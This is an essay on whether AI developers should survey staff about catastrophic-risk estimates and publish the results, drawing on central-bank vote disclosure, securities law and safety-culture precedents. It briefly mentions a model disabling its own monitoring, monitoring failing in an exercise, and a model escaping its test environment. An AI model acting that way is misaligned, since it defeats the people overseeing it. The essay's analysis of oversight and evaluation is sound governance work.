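Dropping the extreme estimates would also hide any real warnings among them. Written reasons would help readers recognize those warnings. Readers could ignore a high estimate with no argument behind it and ask the company about an estimate that cites a specific test, such as one in which the newest model disabled its own monitoring.

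Publishing researchers' reasons could also make selective quotation worse. A paragraph from a frightened employee is easier to quote than a point on a chart, and a newspaper might print it without mentioning that 990 colleagues disagreed. Few people would read a thousand explanations, so most would depend on a summary. If the developer wrote the summary, it could give its own position the best arguments.

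### Treating the median as a measurement

The median is also likely to mislead people, though less obviously. A median of "5%" is the middle of the staff's individual judgments, and a different question or mix of staff could have changed it. But it looks like the rate of a side effect in a drug trial, which comes from counting the patients who fell ill, and there is no similar count of catastrophes caused by advanced AI.

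Surveying more people can make this misunderstanding worse. With 1,000 randomly chosen researchers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the 469th lowest answer to the 532nd. People tend to give round numbers, so both answers could easily be 5%, and the company could then report a median of 5% with a margin of error of zero. That margin would describe only how well the survey had captured staff opinion, and the researchers could still be wrong about the risk by a factor of a hundred.

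A single number from the spread is also easy to repeat, so Morris and Shin's argument applies to it best. Once newspapers and investors are using 5%, officials who privately think 1% or 15% more plausible may use it too, because they won't have to defend it. They might multiply it by the world's population of about eight billion and announce an expected 400 million deaths from an extinction risk. At 0.5%, the result would be 40 million. Either figure would justify serious precautions, but the calculation makes a rough judgment look like an actuarial estimate.

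Publishing researchers' reasons would show the assumptions behind the number. One researcher might reach 5% by giving very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Another might be certain that it will arrive by then and put the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If it does arrive, the first researcher's estimate should double to 10%, while the second's should stay at 5%. A reader who had only the median would not know whether to change it.

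Reasons would also help when a developer asks staff for a rating such as "low" or "medium" instead of a probability. Two researchers can agree that a risk is 1% and choose different ratings because one of them finds 1% acceptable. In *What Kind of Transparency?*, Frankel and Kartik (2015) similarly distinguish what a central bank knows about its policy's effects from what it wants to achieve. In their model, openness about the effects is desirable, but openness about the goals may not be, because the public's doubts about the goals can restrain a bank tempted to create surprise inflation. A developer's staff survey has no obvious equivalent of that temptation. Outsiders would want to know both what the researchers expect and how much risk they would tolerate, because more testing might settle a disagreement about expectations but probably not one about tolerance.

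## Who could hold a developer to account, and what publication would expose it to

Outsiders can read a spread of risk judgments correctly and still be unable to do anything about it. Critics raised the same problem about the European Central Bank in 1999, its first year of setting interest rates. They complained that the bank had great power and that hardly anyone could challenge how it used that power.

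### Who answers for a decision

In *Alice in Euroland*, Willem Buiter (1999), who then sat on the Bank of England's committee, urged the ECB to publish its members' votes by name. He thought members should answer individually for their votes. He saw no merit in members publicly defending a decision they had opposed, since a false show of unity makes it harder to predict what the bank will do next. He also thought secrecy would encourage too much compromise and strengthen the bank's president.

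Buiter also did not expect the votes to stay secret. Seventeen council members and many staff would know the result, and he predicted that national leaders would learn it within five minutes. The Belgian governor leaked voting records as early as February 1999. Borrowing a distinction from contract theory, Buiter argued that national politicians could observe the votes, but the European Parliament, which oversees the ECB, could not verify them. A governor could therefore give in to pressure from home without having to justify the vote to the parliament.

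Otmar Issing, a member of the ECB's executive board, defended collective responsibility. In *The monetary policy of the ECB* (1999), he argued that the public could judge the bank by its results, because it had defined price stability as inflation below 2% and anyone could compare that with the official figures. He thought publishing votes would expose governors to pressure and make their discussions less frank. Christopher Huhne, who had written the European Parliament's report on the ECB's accountability, disagreed. According to European Sources Online, he thought published votes would help keep the bank's official summaries accurate.

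Issing's argument works for inflation because statisticians measure it every month. Even so, Buiter objected that the ECB would need years, possibly decades, to build a track record, and that without its forecasts nobody could tell skill from luck. The problem is much worse for catastrophic risk, because a record without catastrophes reveals little about the danger.

Buiter's argument doesn't apply straightforwardly either, because it would be unfair to hold researchers responsible for a rating they didn't choose. But outsiders can reasonably ask the executives who chose it to explain any gap between the rating and the spread of researchers' judgments.

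Suppose a developer rates a risk "low" in its report and 400 of its 1,000 researchers would have said "medium". A regulator who saw that gap could ask the executives specifically what the 400 had seen and why it didn't change the rating. The executives might have a good answer, such as that the 400 had never used the model or that most staff hadn't read some of the test results, so the gap wouldn't prove the rating wrong.

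Buiter's distinction applies here, because managers can already observe a lot of disagreement in meetings and on internal chat, while outsiders cannot verify how much there is. Publishing an anonymous spread would give outsiders a figure without revealing to managers who said what.

### Two models of reappointment

Publishing votes might also help a government decide which committee members to keep. Hans Gersbach and Volker Hahn studied this in two models and reached opposite conclusions.

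*Should the individual voting records of central bankers be published?* (Gersbach and Hahn, 2008) models a committee whose members differ in competence. Able members usually recognize the right interest rate, and the others can only guess. Members know whether they are able, but the government doesn't, and all of them badly want to keep their jobs. When the voting record is secret, less able members sensibly wait to hear their colleagues and then vote with them. If the bank publishes the record, waiting would reveal that they are less able, so they speak early and guess.

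The table applies their formulas to a committee of three. Each member has a 50% chance of being able, and able members are right 80% of the time.

| | Chance of a wrong decision, record secret | Chance of a wrong decision, record published |
|---|---|---|
| First term | 22.6% | 28.2% |
| Second term | 21.4% | 20.5% |

Publication helps the government choose a better committee for the second term, but this reduces errors in that term by only about 0.9 percentage points, after publication raised them by 5.6 points in the first. The benefit is small because the government sometimes dismisses an able member who was unlucky or keeps a weak one who guessed right, and half of all replacements are weak too. Gersbach and Hahn found that the harm exceeded the benefit in every case they calculated with more than one member. If members couldn't be reappointed, the weaker ones would have no reason to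 pretend to be competent.

In Gersbach and Hahn's *Voting Transparency, Conflicting Interests, and the Appointment of Central Bankers* (2004), central bankers differ in what they want. Publishing their votes helps because the government can then replace those whose preferences differ from the public's, and because those who fear being replaced may vote as the public would like. An earlier version, *Voting Transparency and Conflicting Interests in Central Bank Councils*, found that council members gained nothing by misrepresenting their preferences, so their votes showed the government what they wanted.

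The two models reach different results because pretending has different consequences in each. A member who pretends to be competent casts a random vote, which makes the decision worse, whereas one who pretends to share the public's goals benefits the public by voting for the policy it wants.

A staff survey is closer to the competence model, since it mainly asks researchers what they know. In a survey, answering "don't know" is the equivalent of waiting for better-informed colleagues. If a developer published names, an engineer who had never studied catastrophic risk might write 3% to avoid looking ignorant, and readers would count that guess alongside informed estimates. Questions about how much risk is acceptable are closer to the preferences model, but outsiders don't appoint a developer's researchers and couldn't use the answers to replace them.

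### New members who want to look tough

Committee members may also act to impress the public. A new member who seems tough on inflation can lead people to expect lower inflation, which helps keep it down. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, looked for this behaviour in 1,246 votes from 142 Bank of England meetings between 1997 and 2009.

Once members had served in more than 18 meetings, they were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher of the two interest rates under discussion, after adjusting for each member's general leanings and the economic conditions at each meeting. The drop was larger among members who were more tolerant of inflation, as one would expect if they had been trying hardest to hide that tolerance. Members' estimated ability to read the economy hardly changed, so learning on the job doesn't seem to explain the drop.

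Hansen and McMahon concluded that this signalling was beneficial. In their simulations, a committee whose members signalled made an average of 4.0 wrong decisions over five years, compared with 6.3 for one whose members didn't. They therefore favour publishing individual votes. The comparison depends on their model, though, since they had no votes from a period when the Bank kept them secret.

A new safety researcher might similarly give a high risk estimate under their own name to look serious about the danger. Hansen and McMahon found that such signalling has a benefit in central banking, where convincing people that a banker is tough helps to reduce inflation. But convincing people that a researcher is worried doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on the worry.

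### Pressure from whoever controls the job

Christian Noyer, the ECB's vice-president, said in The Irish Times' *ECB cool on transparency debate* that if Germany were in a slump while Ireland boomed, the press in each country would push its central bank governor to ignore conditions elsewhere. Gersbach and Hahn (2009), in *Voting Transparency in a Monetary Union*, modelled this problem and found that publishing votes lowers welfare when national politicians appoint the voting members.

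Defenders of publication blame the appointment rules. Angeloni (2020), in *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed?*, points out that presidents of regional Federal Reserve banks cast only 5 of the 12 votes on the FOMC, and that the Fed's board in Washington approves their appointment. At the ECB, national governors cast 16 of 22 votes, or 15 of 21 depending on the rotation, and European institutions have no say in choosing them. Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, thinks these institutions should have a say. Gersbach and Hahn, in *Should ECB minutes be published*, agree that publishing names would be worth reconsidering if European institutions appointed all the members. In the meantime, they would accept minutes without names.

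Eichengreen, in *ECB should vote in favour of transparency to improve trust*, would not wait for that reform. One reason not to wait, given in a column in The Jordan Times, is that governors also need to persuade their colleagues, and a governor who simply obeyed a government would lose their respect and end up in the minority.

At a developer, the pressure would come from the employer. Changing how people are appointed could not remove it, because a company has to be able to manage its staff. The alternative is to stop managers from seeing individual answers, for example by having an outside organization collect them.

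### Who has power over a developer

A company's directors can delay a release or dismiss the chief executive, so they are the most obvious people to question a gap between staff opinion and the official rating. Anthropic also has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to get the trust's approval for the reviewers and to brief the trust regularly. Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke to the trust, and his time at the Federal Reserve and his review of the Bank of England make him unusually well placed to ask how much of a committee's disagreement the public should see.

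The trust or the board could ask for a staff survey without publishing the results. Publication matters more if outsiders doubt that these bodies could or would use their powers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but reinstated him within days, after investors objected and over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

That episode also showed how much power staff have when they act together, although they used it to defend their chief executive against the board. A published spread could show worried researchers how many colleagues share their concern. If 300 of 1,000 think the official rating is too low but each assumes that only a handful of colleagues agree, seeing the number might encourage them to raise the issue together.

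Investors have influence too, but their interests only partly match the public's. Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however many people a catastrophe harms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against responsible AI development for humanity's long-term benefit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty could make some investors value the stock less. Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can, and for a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough.

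Customers could ask about the gap before signing a contract. A bank buying an AI model would probably care more about whether it will leak account details than whether it adds to the risk of human extinction, so most customers would be a weak check.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. The act exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer would not automatically break the law by publishing a risk rating that most of its staff disagreed with. But the spread of researchers' judgments could help an investigator decide whether the rating was reasonable. The European Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine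 them.

A regulator with these powers could request staff survey results in private. Publishing them would let journalists and legislators see whether the regulator had ignored a large gap.

### What investors and investigators could use

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which made its statements of opinion a more serious legal matter. In the leading case, the pharmacy company Omnicare had said in its share-offering documents that it believed it was complying with the law. Investors argued that these opinions were untrue or left out important facts, according to Midpage's summary, *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

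The Supreme Court held that an opinion isn't unlawful just because it turns out to be wrong. According to Haynes Boone's *Omnicare* (2015), a company can still be liable for an opinion in its offering documents if it doesn't genuinely hold the opinion or supports it with a false statement of fact. It can also be liable if it misleads a reasonable investor by leaving out important facts about the basis for the opinion.

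The Court gave an example close to a staff survey, in which six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts that it is legal. The company can say it believes the practice is legal without mentioning the junior lawyer, even if the doubts later prove correct, because investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion. By the same reasoning, a developer could probably call a risk "low" without mentioning one researcher who disagreed. If its own survey had found that 400 of 1,000 researchers disagreed, investors would have a better argument that it should have told them.

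Investors would still find it hard to win. *Winston prevails for Omnicare in landmark Supreme Court Securities Act case*, by Omnicare's lawyers, Winston & Strawn, quotes the Court's warning that identifying a misleading omission is "no small task". For statements outside the offering documents, such as later risk reports, they usually also have to show that the company meant to mislead them or was reckless. *Limitations on Omissions Liability for Opinions Following 'Omnicare'* (Silbert and Wesneski, 2023) points out that lower courts have applied the ruling inconsistently, which makes the outcome hard to predict.

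Investors can't easily accuse a company of hiding a survey it has published, but it could still face lawsuits after a fall in its share price, with the survey used as evidence. A company is most exposed to an omission claim if it runs a survey, gets alarming answers and keeps them private, whereas a company that never runs one has no results to omit.

Public statements by named researchers already create some of the same exposure. Before the share sale, The State of AI, a small commentary site, argued that if Anthropic's offering documents played down catastrophic risk, they would contradict the public statements of Evan Hubinger, one of the company's alignment leaders.

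Investigators can also obtain surveys that a company never meant to publish. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents and safeguards. If a developer had told customers that a model was safe when staff had expressed doubts in a survey, the commission could use the survey as evidence of deception, and people suing over an injury could use it to argue that the company knew about the danger.

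In 2016 Boeing surveyed employees who carried out safety work on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Of those who responded, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A congressional investigation made the results public in 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Publishing them earlier would have embarrassed Boeing, but it might have led someone to ask about the pressure before the crashes.

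### Competitors and the option of not asking

A developer that published alone could look more dangerous than rivals whose staff were just as worried. Competitors could quote its figures to customers and learn from its researchers' timelines. If the median forecast for some ability moved from 2030 to 2028 soon after an internal model finished training, rivals would have a good clue about what that model could do.

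Companies might publish anyway because, according to economic theory, outsiders can infer bad news from silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed this separately in 1981. Suppose researchers at three developers put a risk at 2%, 6% and 10%, and outsiders know that each company has asked its researchers. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume the average, 6%, for all three. The developer at 2% publishes to look safer. Outsiders now assume an average of 8% for the other two, so the developer at 6% publishes as well. Outsiders can then infer that the third developer's figure is 10%.

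Outsiders can't treat a company's silence as a sign of bad news if they don't know whether it has surveyed its researchers. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company with bad news can then stay silent and pass for one with no news. Developers could still stay silent under a rule requiring them to publish any survey they run, and the rule would give them a new reason not to run one. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the survey itself.

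### Hospitals, aircraft and nuclear plants

Other dangerous industries have surveyed staff about safety for decades, and their experience suggests when publishing the results leads companies to stop doing the surveys. England's National Health Service runs an annual staff survey and publishes the results for each hospital trust by name. Staff say whether they would be happy with the standard of care if a friend or relative needed treatment, and whether they feel secure raising concerns about unsafe practice. Trusts have to take part, and the survey has run since 2003 despite many embarrassing results.

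Publication didn't always lead to action. The public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust where patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009, listed staff and patient surveys among the warning signs the authorities had missed.

The United States has relied more on confidentiality. Hundreds of hospitals have voluntarily sent safety-culture results to a federal database that publishes combined figures without naming the hospitals. Hospitals can also share certain safety information with approved organizations, and a 2005 law keeps that information out of most lawsuits. Congress passed the law because it believed hospitals would otherwise report less.

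Even anonymous survey results can worry an industry. NASA interviewed roughly 24,000 airline pilots about safety problems between 2001 and 2004. When the Associated Press requested the results, the agency refused, partly because they might damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. After objections in Congress, NASA released an edited version at the end of 2007. The interviews had ended before the dispute, so it can't have stopped them.

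American nuclear operators chose greater secrecy. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and assesses their safety culture. It doesn't publish its ratings. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how it instead reported them to a meeting of the industry's chief executives, who knew that an accident at one plant could ruin them all. Insurers have also used the ratings to set premiums.

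These cases suggest that surveys with published, named results can last when participation is compulsory, while voluntary schemes tend to come with a promise of confidentiality. A developer's voluntary promise to publish therefore looks fragile, especially after the first bad result. The cases don't measure the effect of publication, because none compares similar organizations with and without it. The surveys also mostly cover working conditions and events that staff have seen, which are easier to act on than an estimate of catastrophic risk.

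### Hiring people who give comfortable answers

Hiring and resignations can change a spread even if nobody changes their mind, and a developer that has to run a survey could exploit this. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 researchers think the official rating is too low. Over a year, 100 of those 300 leave, and it hires 500 people, of whom 50 agree that the rating is too low. The proportion who hold that view falls from 30% to 18%.

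Outsiders would struggle to prove that this was deliberate. Worried people may leave by choice, and a company may prefer optimists without thinking about the survey. Publishing separate results for people who had also answered the year before would help. In this example, 200 of the remaining 900, or 22%, would still think the rating too low, so the new hires would explain only part of the fall. Including the last answers of the 100 who left would bring the figure back to 30%.

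A developer seems less likely to deliberately hire researchers who will give reassuring answers than to reword a question or quietly drop the survey. Hiring that way is slow and expensive, and a developer that avoided everyone worried about AI would turn away many of the people best able to find faults in its models.

### Whistleblowers and resident evaluators

Whistleblower law protects researchers who report particular kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but it does not protect their opinions in general. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company may not retaliate,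 and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Employees of listed companies, which now include Anthropic, also have federal protection when they report suspected securities fraud.

A researcher who writes "20%" in a survey hasn't identified a specific danger or violation, so these laws might not protect them if a manager found out who wrote it. Anthropic's policy has a similar limit. In March 2026, the company published expanded channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, rules against retaliation, and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. Someone who thinks the company followed every rule and still underestimated the risk has no breach to report. A developer that wanted honest answers would need to promise not to identify or punish anyone for a survey response, and outsiders would need a way to check that it kept that promise.

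Independent evaluators working inside a company might hold it to account. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each evaluator's work. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

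Evaluators with this kind of access can presumably talk to researchers, unlike the METR reviewers who worked only from Anthropic's August risk report. A few conversations would still be a small sample, chosen partly by who was willing to talk. If the company gave them a staff list and let them run the survey, they could contact everyone, keep individual answers from managers and report how many people declined to respond. They could also tell outsiders if the company cancelled the survey. But they would still depend on the company for access, which would limit their independence.

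## Ways of publishing staff judgments, compared

A developer could publish anonymous answers from all its technical staff, or break them down by team. It could also name the few people who approve a release, attach a dissenting opinion to its risk report, delay the results for some years, or show them only to a regulator or outside evaluator. Central banks, accident investigators and scientific committees have used versions of most of these.

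### Debating freely before going on record

In 2014 the Bank of England asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, whether it should publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. For his report, *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (Warsh 2014), he listened to recordings of the two-day meetings. He found that on the first day members questioned one another, tried out explanations and dropped some of them. On the second day, each member in turn explained which policy they preferred.

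Warsh recommended publishing transcripts of the second day after five to ten years and not recording the first day, though the minutes would still summarize its main arguments. The London university LSE says that research on the FOMC's transcripts by Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, one of its political scientists, helped persuade the Bank not to transcribe everything. The Independent reported that the Bank chose an eight-year delay. The Bank has since begun releasing transcripts of the meetings at which it decided policy, starting with those from 2015.

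Swank and colleagues predicted that members who have to speak on the record will hold the real debate beforehand. The Bank accepts this and makes the earlier debate an official meeting that everyone attends, so nobody is left out of it. But readers of the second day's transcript can't tell who changed their mind on the first day.

The executives who approve a developer's risk report could argue about the draft off the record, then each write down a rating and the reasons for it. Researchers would answer their survey before that discussion.

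Warsh advised against extending the transcripts to two other Bank committees, for reasons that also apply to AI developers. One committee supervises individual banks and handles their confidential data. The other tries to prevent unlikely financial disasters, so if its members do their jobs well, events will probably never confirm their worst fears. Warsh also thought the second committee was too new to its subject to debate it in public, and suggested revisiting the question in three to five years. These are good reasons not to publish a transcript of the meeting that approves a new model, but weaker reasons to withhold the number of people who agreed, which reveals no confidential data and doesn't inhibit discussion in the same way.

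To protect disagreement, the Riksbank assigns someone to argue against its staff's policy proposal. A researcher or other senior employee takes this role at the meeting where staff present the proposal, about two weeks before the decision, according to Apel and colleagues. Since 2016 the minutes have also included a short summary of these preparatory meetings.

An appointed opponent risks little by objecting, because colleagues know it's their job. For the same reason, outsiders can't treat the objection as anyone's sincere view. Assigned dissent may also be less effective than sincere dissent. In a 2001 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a sincere dissenter came up with more original ideas than people who heard someone playing devil's advocate. A developer could appoint an opponent for each risk report and publish the best objections, but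 would need another way to find out how many researchers believed them.

### Minority opinions

Scientific committees sometimes publish dissents alongside their conclusions. In 1980 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated how many cancers low doses of radiation cause. Most members accepted a compromise between two ways of extrapolating from high doses. In written dissents, the chairman, Edward Radford, argued that the resulting estimates were too low, and another member, Harald Rossi, argued that they were too high. Readers learned how far apart the experts were and which assumption divided them. In 1990 a successor committee produced estimates three to four times higher, partly because it had better data on survivors of the atomic bombs. Radford had been right that the 1980 estimates were too low, but nobody could have known that from the text at the time.

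Members of the US National Transportation Safety Board can attach statements to its accident reports. After an airliner crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, all three members thought the pilots had probably been tired. The chairman, Deborah Hersman, wanted to list fatigue as a contributing factor, but the other two thought the evidence was insufficient. Her statement made that disagreement public. Congress ordered new rules on pilot fatigue in August 2010, though the victims' families had also campaigned for them.

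The closest precedent for a staff survey comes from the investigation of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission, threatened to take his name off its report unless it included his own observations, and the commission printed them as an appendix. There he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. In his memoirs he describes asking three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight early. The engineers wrote about 1 in 200, 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, and the manager eventually gave 1 in 100,000.

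NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, so the engineers' estimates were much closer than the official figure. The engineers answered after an accident, which may have raised their estimates, and Feynman spoke to only a few of them. But NASA could have asked all its engineers the same question in 1985, when the gap between their answers and the official figure would have been most useful.

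Ordinary employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also dissent formally. Someone who disagrees with a draft document can file a "non-concurrence", which managers must answer in writing, and can ask the agency to publish it. A separate process covers disagreements with established positions. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used it to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on newly discovered faults. The Associated Press made his dissent public a year later, and the agency's managers rejected his argument.

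Anthropic has published something similar. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a signed review by two colleagues from the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team and another by METR. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted draft of the internal review. Both sets of reviewers accepted the "very low" risk rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The report's main team did not endorse every concern and chose to publish without waiting for agreement.

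A written dissent gives outsiders reasons they can check, but it doesn't show how many colleagues agree, because some who do may prefer not to sign. If an outside body let other staff add their support anonymously, the developer could publish the number of supporters alongside the dissent.

### What the rules for risk reports already provide

Anthropic's policy already requires the company to collect internal criticism of its risk reports. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and was still listed as current in December, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Its experts write a draft and ask for comprehensive internal feedback. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback before they approve the report, then pass both to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to show the final, unredacted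 report to at least 200 employees.

The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the feedback or to ask employees for a probability. But the decision-makers already receive written criticism before they sign, so Anthropic could add a survey without changing who decides.

The rules on external review are narrower. Anthropic must get a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers "highly capable" models and omits so much that an outsider couldn't meaningfully judge its conclusions. Williams and Freund complained in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework". They wrote before April 2026, when the company gave the trust the power to request a review.

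A required review has fairly strong protections. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, sees a nearly unredacted report, and must say publicly where it disagrees and whether the redactions are reasonable. Anthropic asks for these comments within 30 days.

It is less clear when the requirement applies. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting AI to double the rate of progress. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that this model had not crossed the threshold. Both statements can be true, but people could still disagree about whether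 the next report needs a review.

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's reports, and its recent work shows what disclosure to an evaluator can achieve. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had accelerated its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". The public report had therefore given the company's conclusion without its uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold by July.

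METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR used employee surveys and interviewed about 15 staff. METR could publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Timelines are more sensitive, but most estimates of catastrophic risk would help competitors little, so a developer would have less excuse to redact them.

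Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all voluntarily gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

### The options side by side

| Option | Candour | Preparation | Usefulness to outsiders | Legal exposure | Main basis |
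|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed answers from all technical staff | High, if managers can't see who wrote what | Low | High for the size of a disagreement, low for its causes | Moderate: lawyers can quote the results, but the company hasn't hidden them | Czech vote counts without names helped predict interest rates (Horváth and colleagues) |
| The same, by team | Lower, especially in small teams | Slightly higher, to protect the team's reputation | Higher: can reveal alarm among the people who tested a model | Higher, because it shows what the relevant experts thought | Levy's model of committees that share a reputation |
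| Named statements from the people who approve a release | Lower | High | High for reasoning and for holding someone responsible | High: puts each decision-maker's belief on record | Fuller explanations but less debate at the Riksbank (Apel and colleagues) |
| Written minority opinion | High for the author, unknown for everyone else | High | High for reasons, low for numbers | High: proves that the company knew of a specific doubt | Radiation committee and Challenger dissents |
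| Named record, published years later | Somewhat reduced | Somewhat higher | Low for current decisions, high for historians | Postponed, though investigators may get the record sooner | Newcomers at the Fed changed their behaviour despite a five-year delay (Hansen and colleagues) |
| Disclosure only to a regulator or evaluator | High, if staff trust the recipient | Moderate, if the recipient asks follow-up questions | Depends on what the recipient may publish | Lower in public, but the regulator can act on it | METR's partly redacted assessment |

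Most of the table is extrapolation. None of these cases involved a large group of employees estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and the legal exposure column is inferred from the Omnicare decision, not from lawsuits over staff surveys.

Delaying publication looks like the weakest option for AI. Warsh chose a delay of five to ten years based partly on the length of business cycles and members' terms. Anthropic replaces its risk reports within six months, so after eight years outsiders would be reading about models no longer in use. The Fed's experience also suggests that even a long delay doesn't fully restore candour.

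The anonymous survey can show that 300 researchers disagree with a rating, and the named statements show which executives approved it and why, so each makes up for a weakness in the other.

### A complete survey

Suppose a developer has 1,000 people who have worked on the research, engineering, safety or security of its models for at least three months. An outside body gets the staff list, sends everyone a personal link to a survey, and stores the answers where the company can't see them. The survey runs for two weeks, before anyone circulates a draft of the risk report. People who have left since the previous survey also receive it, but the outside body reports their answers separately.

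The questions could be:

1. "Consider the models we use or sell today, with today's safeguards. What is the probability that one of them plays a necessary part in killing more than 10,000 people in the next 12 months (a) through its own misbehaviour, (b) through deliberate misuse?"
2. "Now include every AI system that anyone may build, with whatever safeguards you expect. What is the probability that AI plays a necessary part in killing more than 10,000 people in a single event by the end of 2030? By the end of 2040?"
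3. "What is the probability that, by the end of 2028, AI could do all the work of our research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what they cost?"
4. "Would you call the risk in 1(a) very low, low, medium or high? What is the highest probability in 1(a) at which you would still release the models?"
5. "What is the probability that an outside evaluator will report in the next 12 months that one of our models got out of its test environment?"
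6. "How many hours have you spent using our most capable model? Have you read its test results?"
7. "What evidence most influenced your answer to 1(a)?" (Up to 100 words.)

People could type any percentage, and the form would show it as a frequency before they continued, such as "1 in 10,000" for 0.01%. Every question would allow "don't know". These choices follow METR's advice to Anthropic to survey more people and offer finer answers. The third question uses part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, so the answers can be compared with an official finding. The company would also have to publish its own answer to 1(a), since "low" can't be compared directly with a percentage.

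If 820 people answered, the outside body might publish this for 1(a), with invented numbers and reasons:

| Probability | People | Most common reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01% | 330 | Tests suggest the models couldn't do this without anyone noticing |
| 0.01% to below 0.1% | 215 | Safeguards are good, but tests may miss rare behaviour |
| 0.1% to below 1% | 120 | Staff give models too much access to internal systems |
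| 1% to below 10% | 55 | Monitoring failed in a recent exercise |
| 10% or more | 10 | No common reason |
| Don't know | 90 | Hadn't used the newest model |

The response rate is 82%, and 65 people put the risk at 1% or more. That is 6.5% of staff if none of the 180 people who didn't reply share that view, and 24.5% if all of them do. Answers to question 6 might show that 40 of the 65 were among the 200 respondents who had used the newest model for more than 50 hours. In that case, 20% of these experienced users would have put the risk at 1% or more, compared with 4% of the other respondents, and outsiders would know to ask about the exercise in which monitoring failed.

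The outside body would write the summary of reasons, and the company could remove trade secrets but not criticism. To avoid a one-sided follow-up like Anthropic's, the outside body would test the wording beforehand on about 20 people with a range of views and wouldn't ask anyone to reconsider an answer.

The questions would stay the same from one survey to the next. To test a better wording, the outside body could give it to a random half of the staff and the old wording to the other half, then measure how much of any change in the answers came from the wording. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 people would spend about 333 hours on the survey, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The company should decide in advance which results would require a response. For example, if a fifth of respondents chose a higher rating than the official one, the executives who approved the report would have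 to explain in writing why they disagreed.

### How an anonymous answer can escape

Removing names doesn't protect people if readers can use subtraction to work out what someone answered. Suppose a team of eight gives an average risk of 10%. One person leaves, the other seven repeat their earlier answers, and the team's average falls to 6%. The eight answers added up to 80 and the remaining seven add up to 42, so the person who left must have answered 38%.

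In practice some of the seven would change their answers, which would make the calculation less accurate. If their average had moved by one point, the estimate of 38% would be off by seven points. But former teammates would still have a good idea of who had been worried. A full distribution is more revealing than an average, since anyone could see that the dot at 38% had disappeared.

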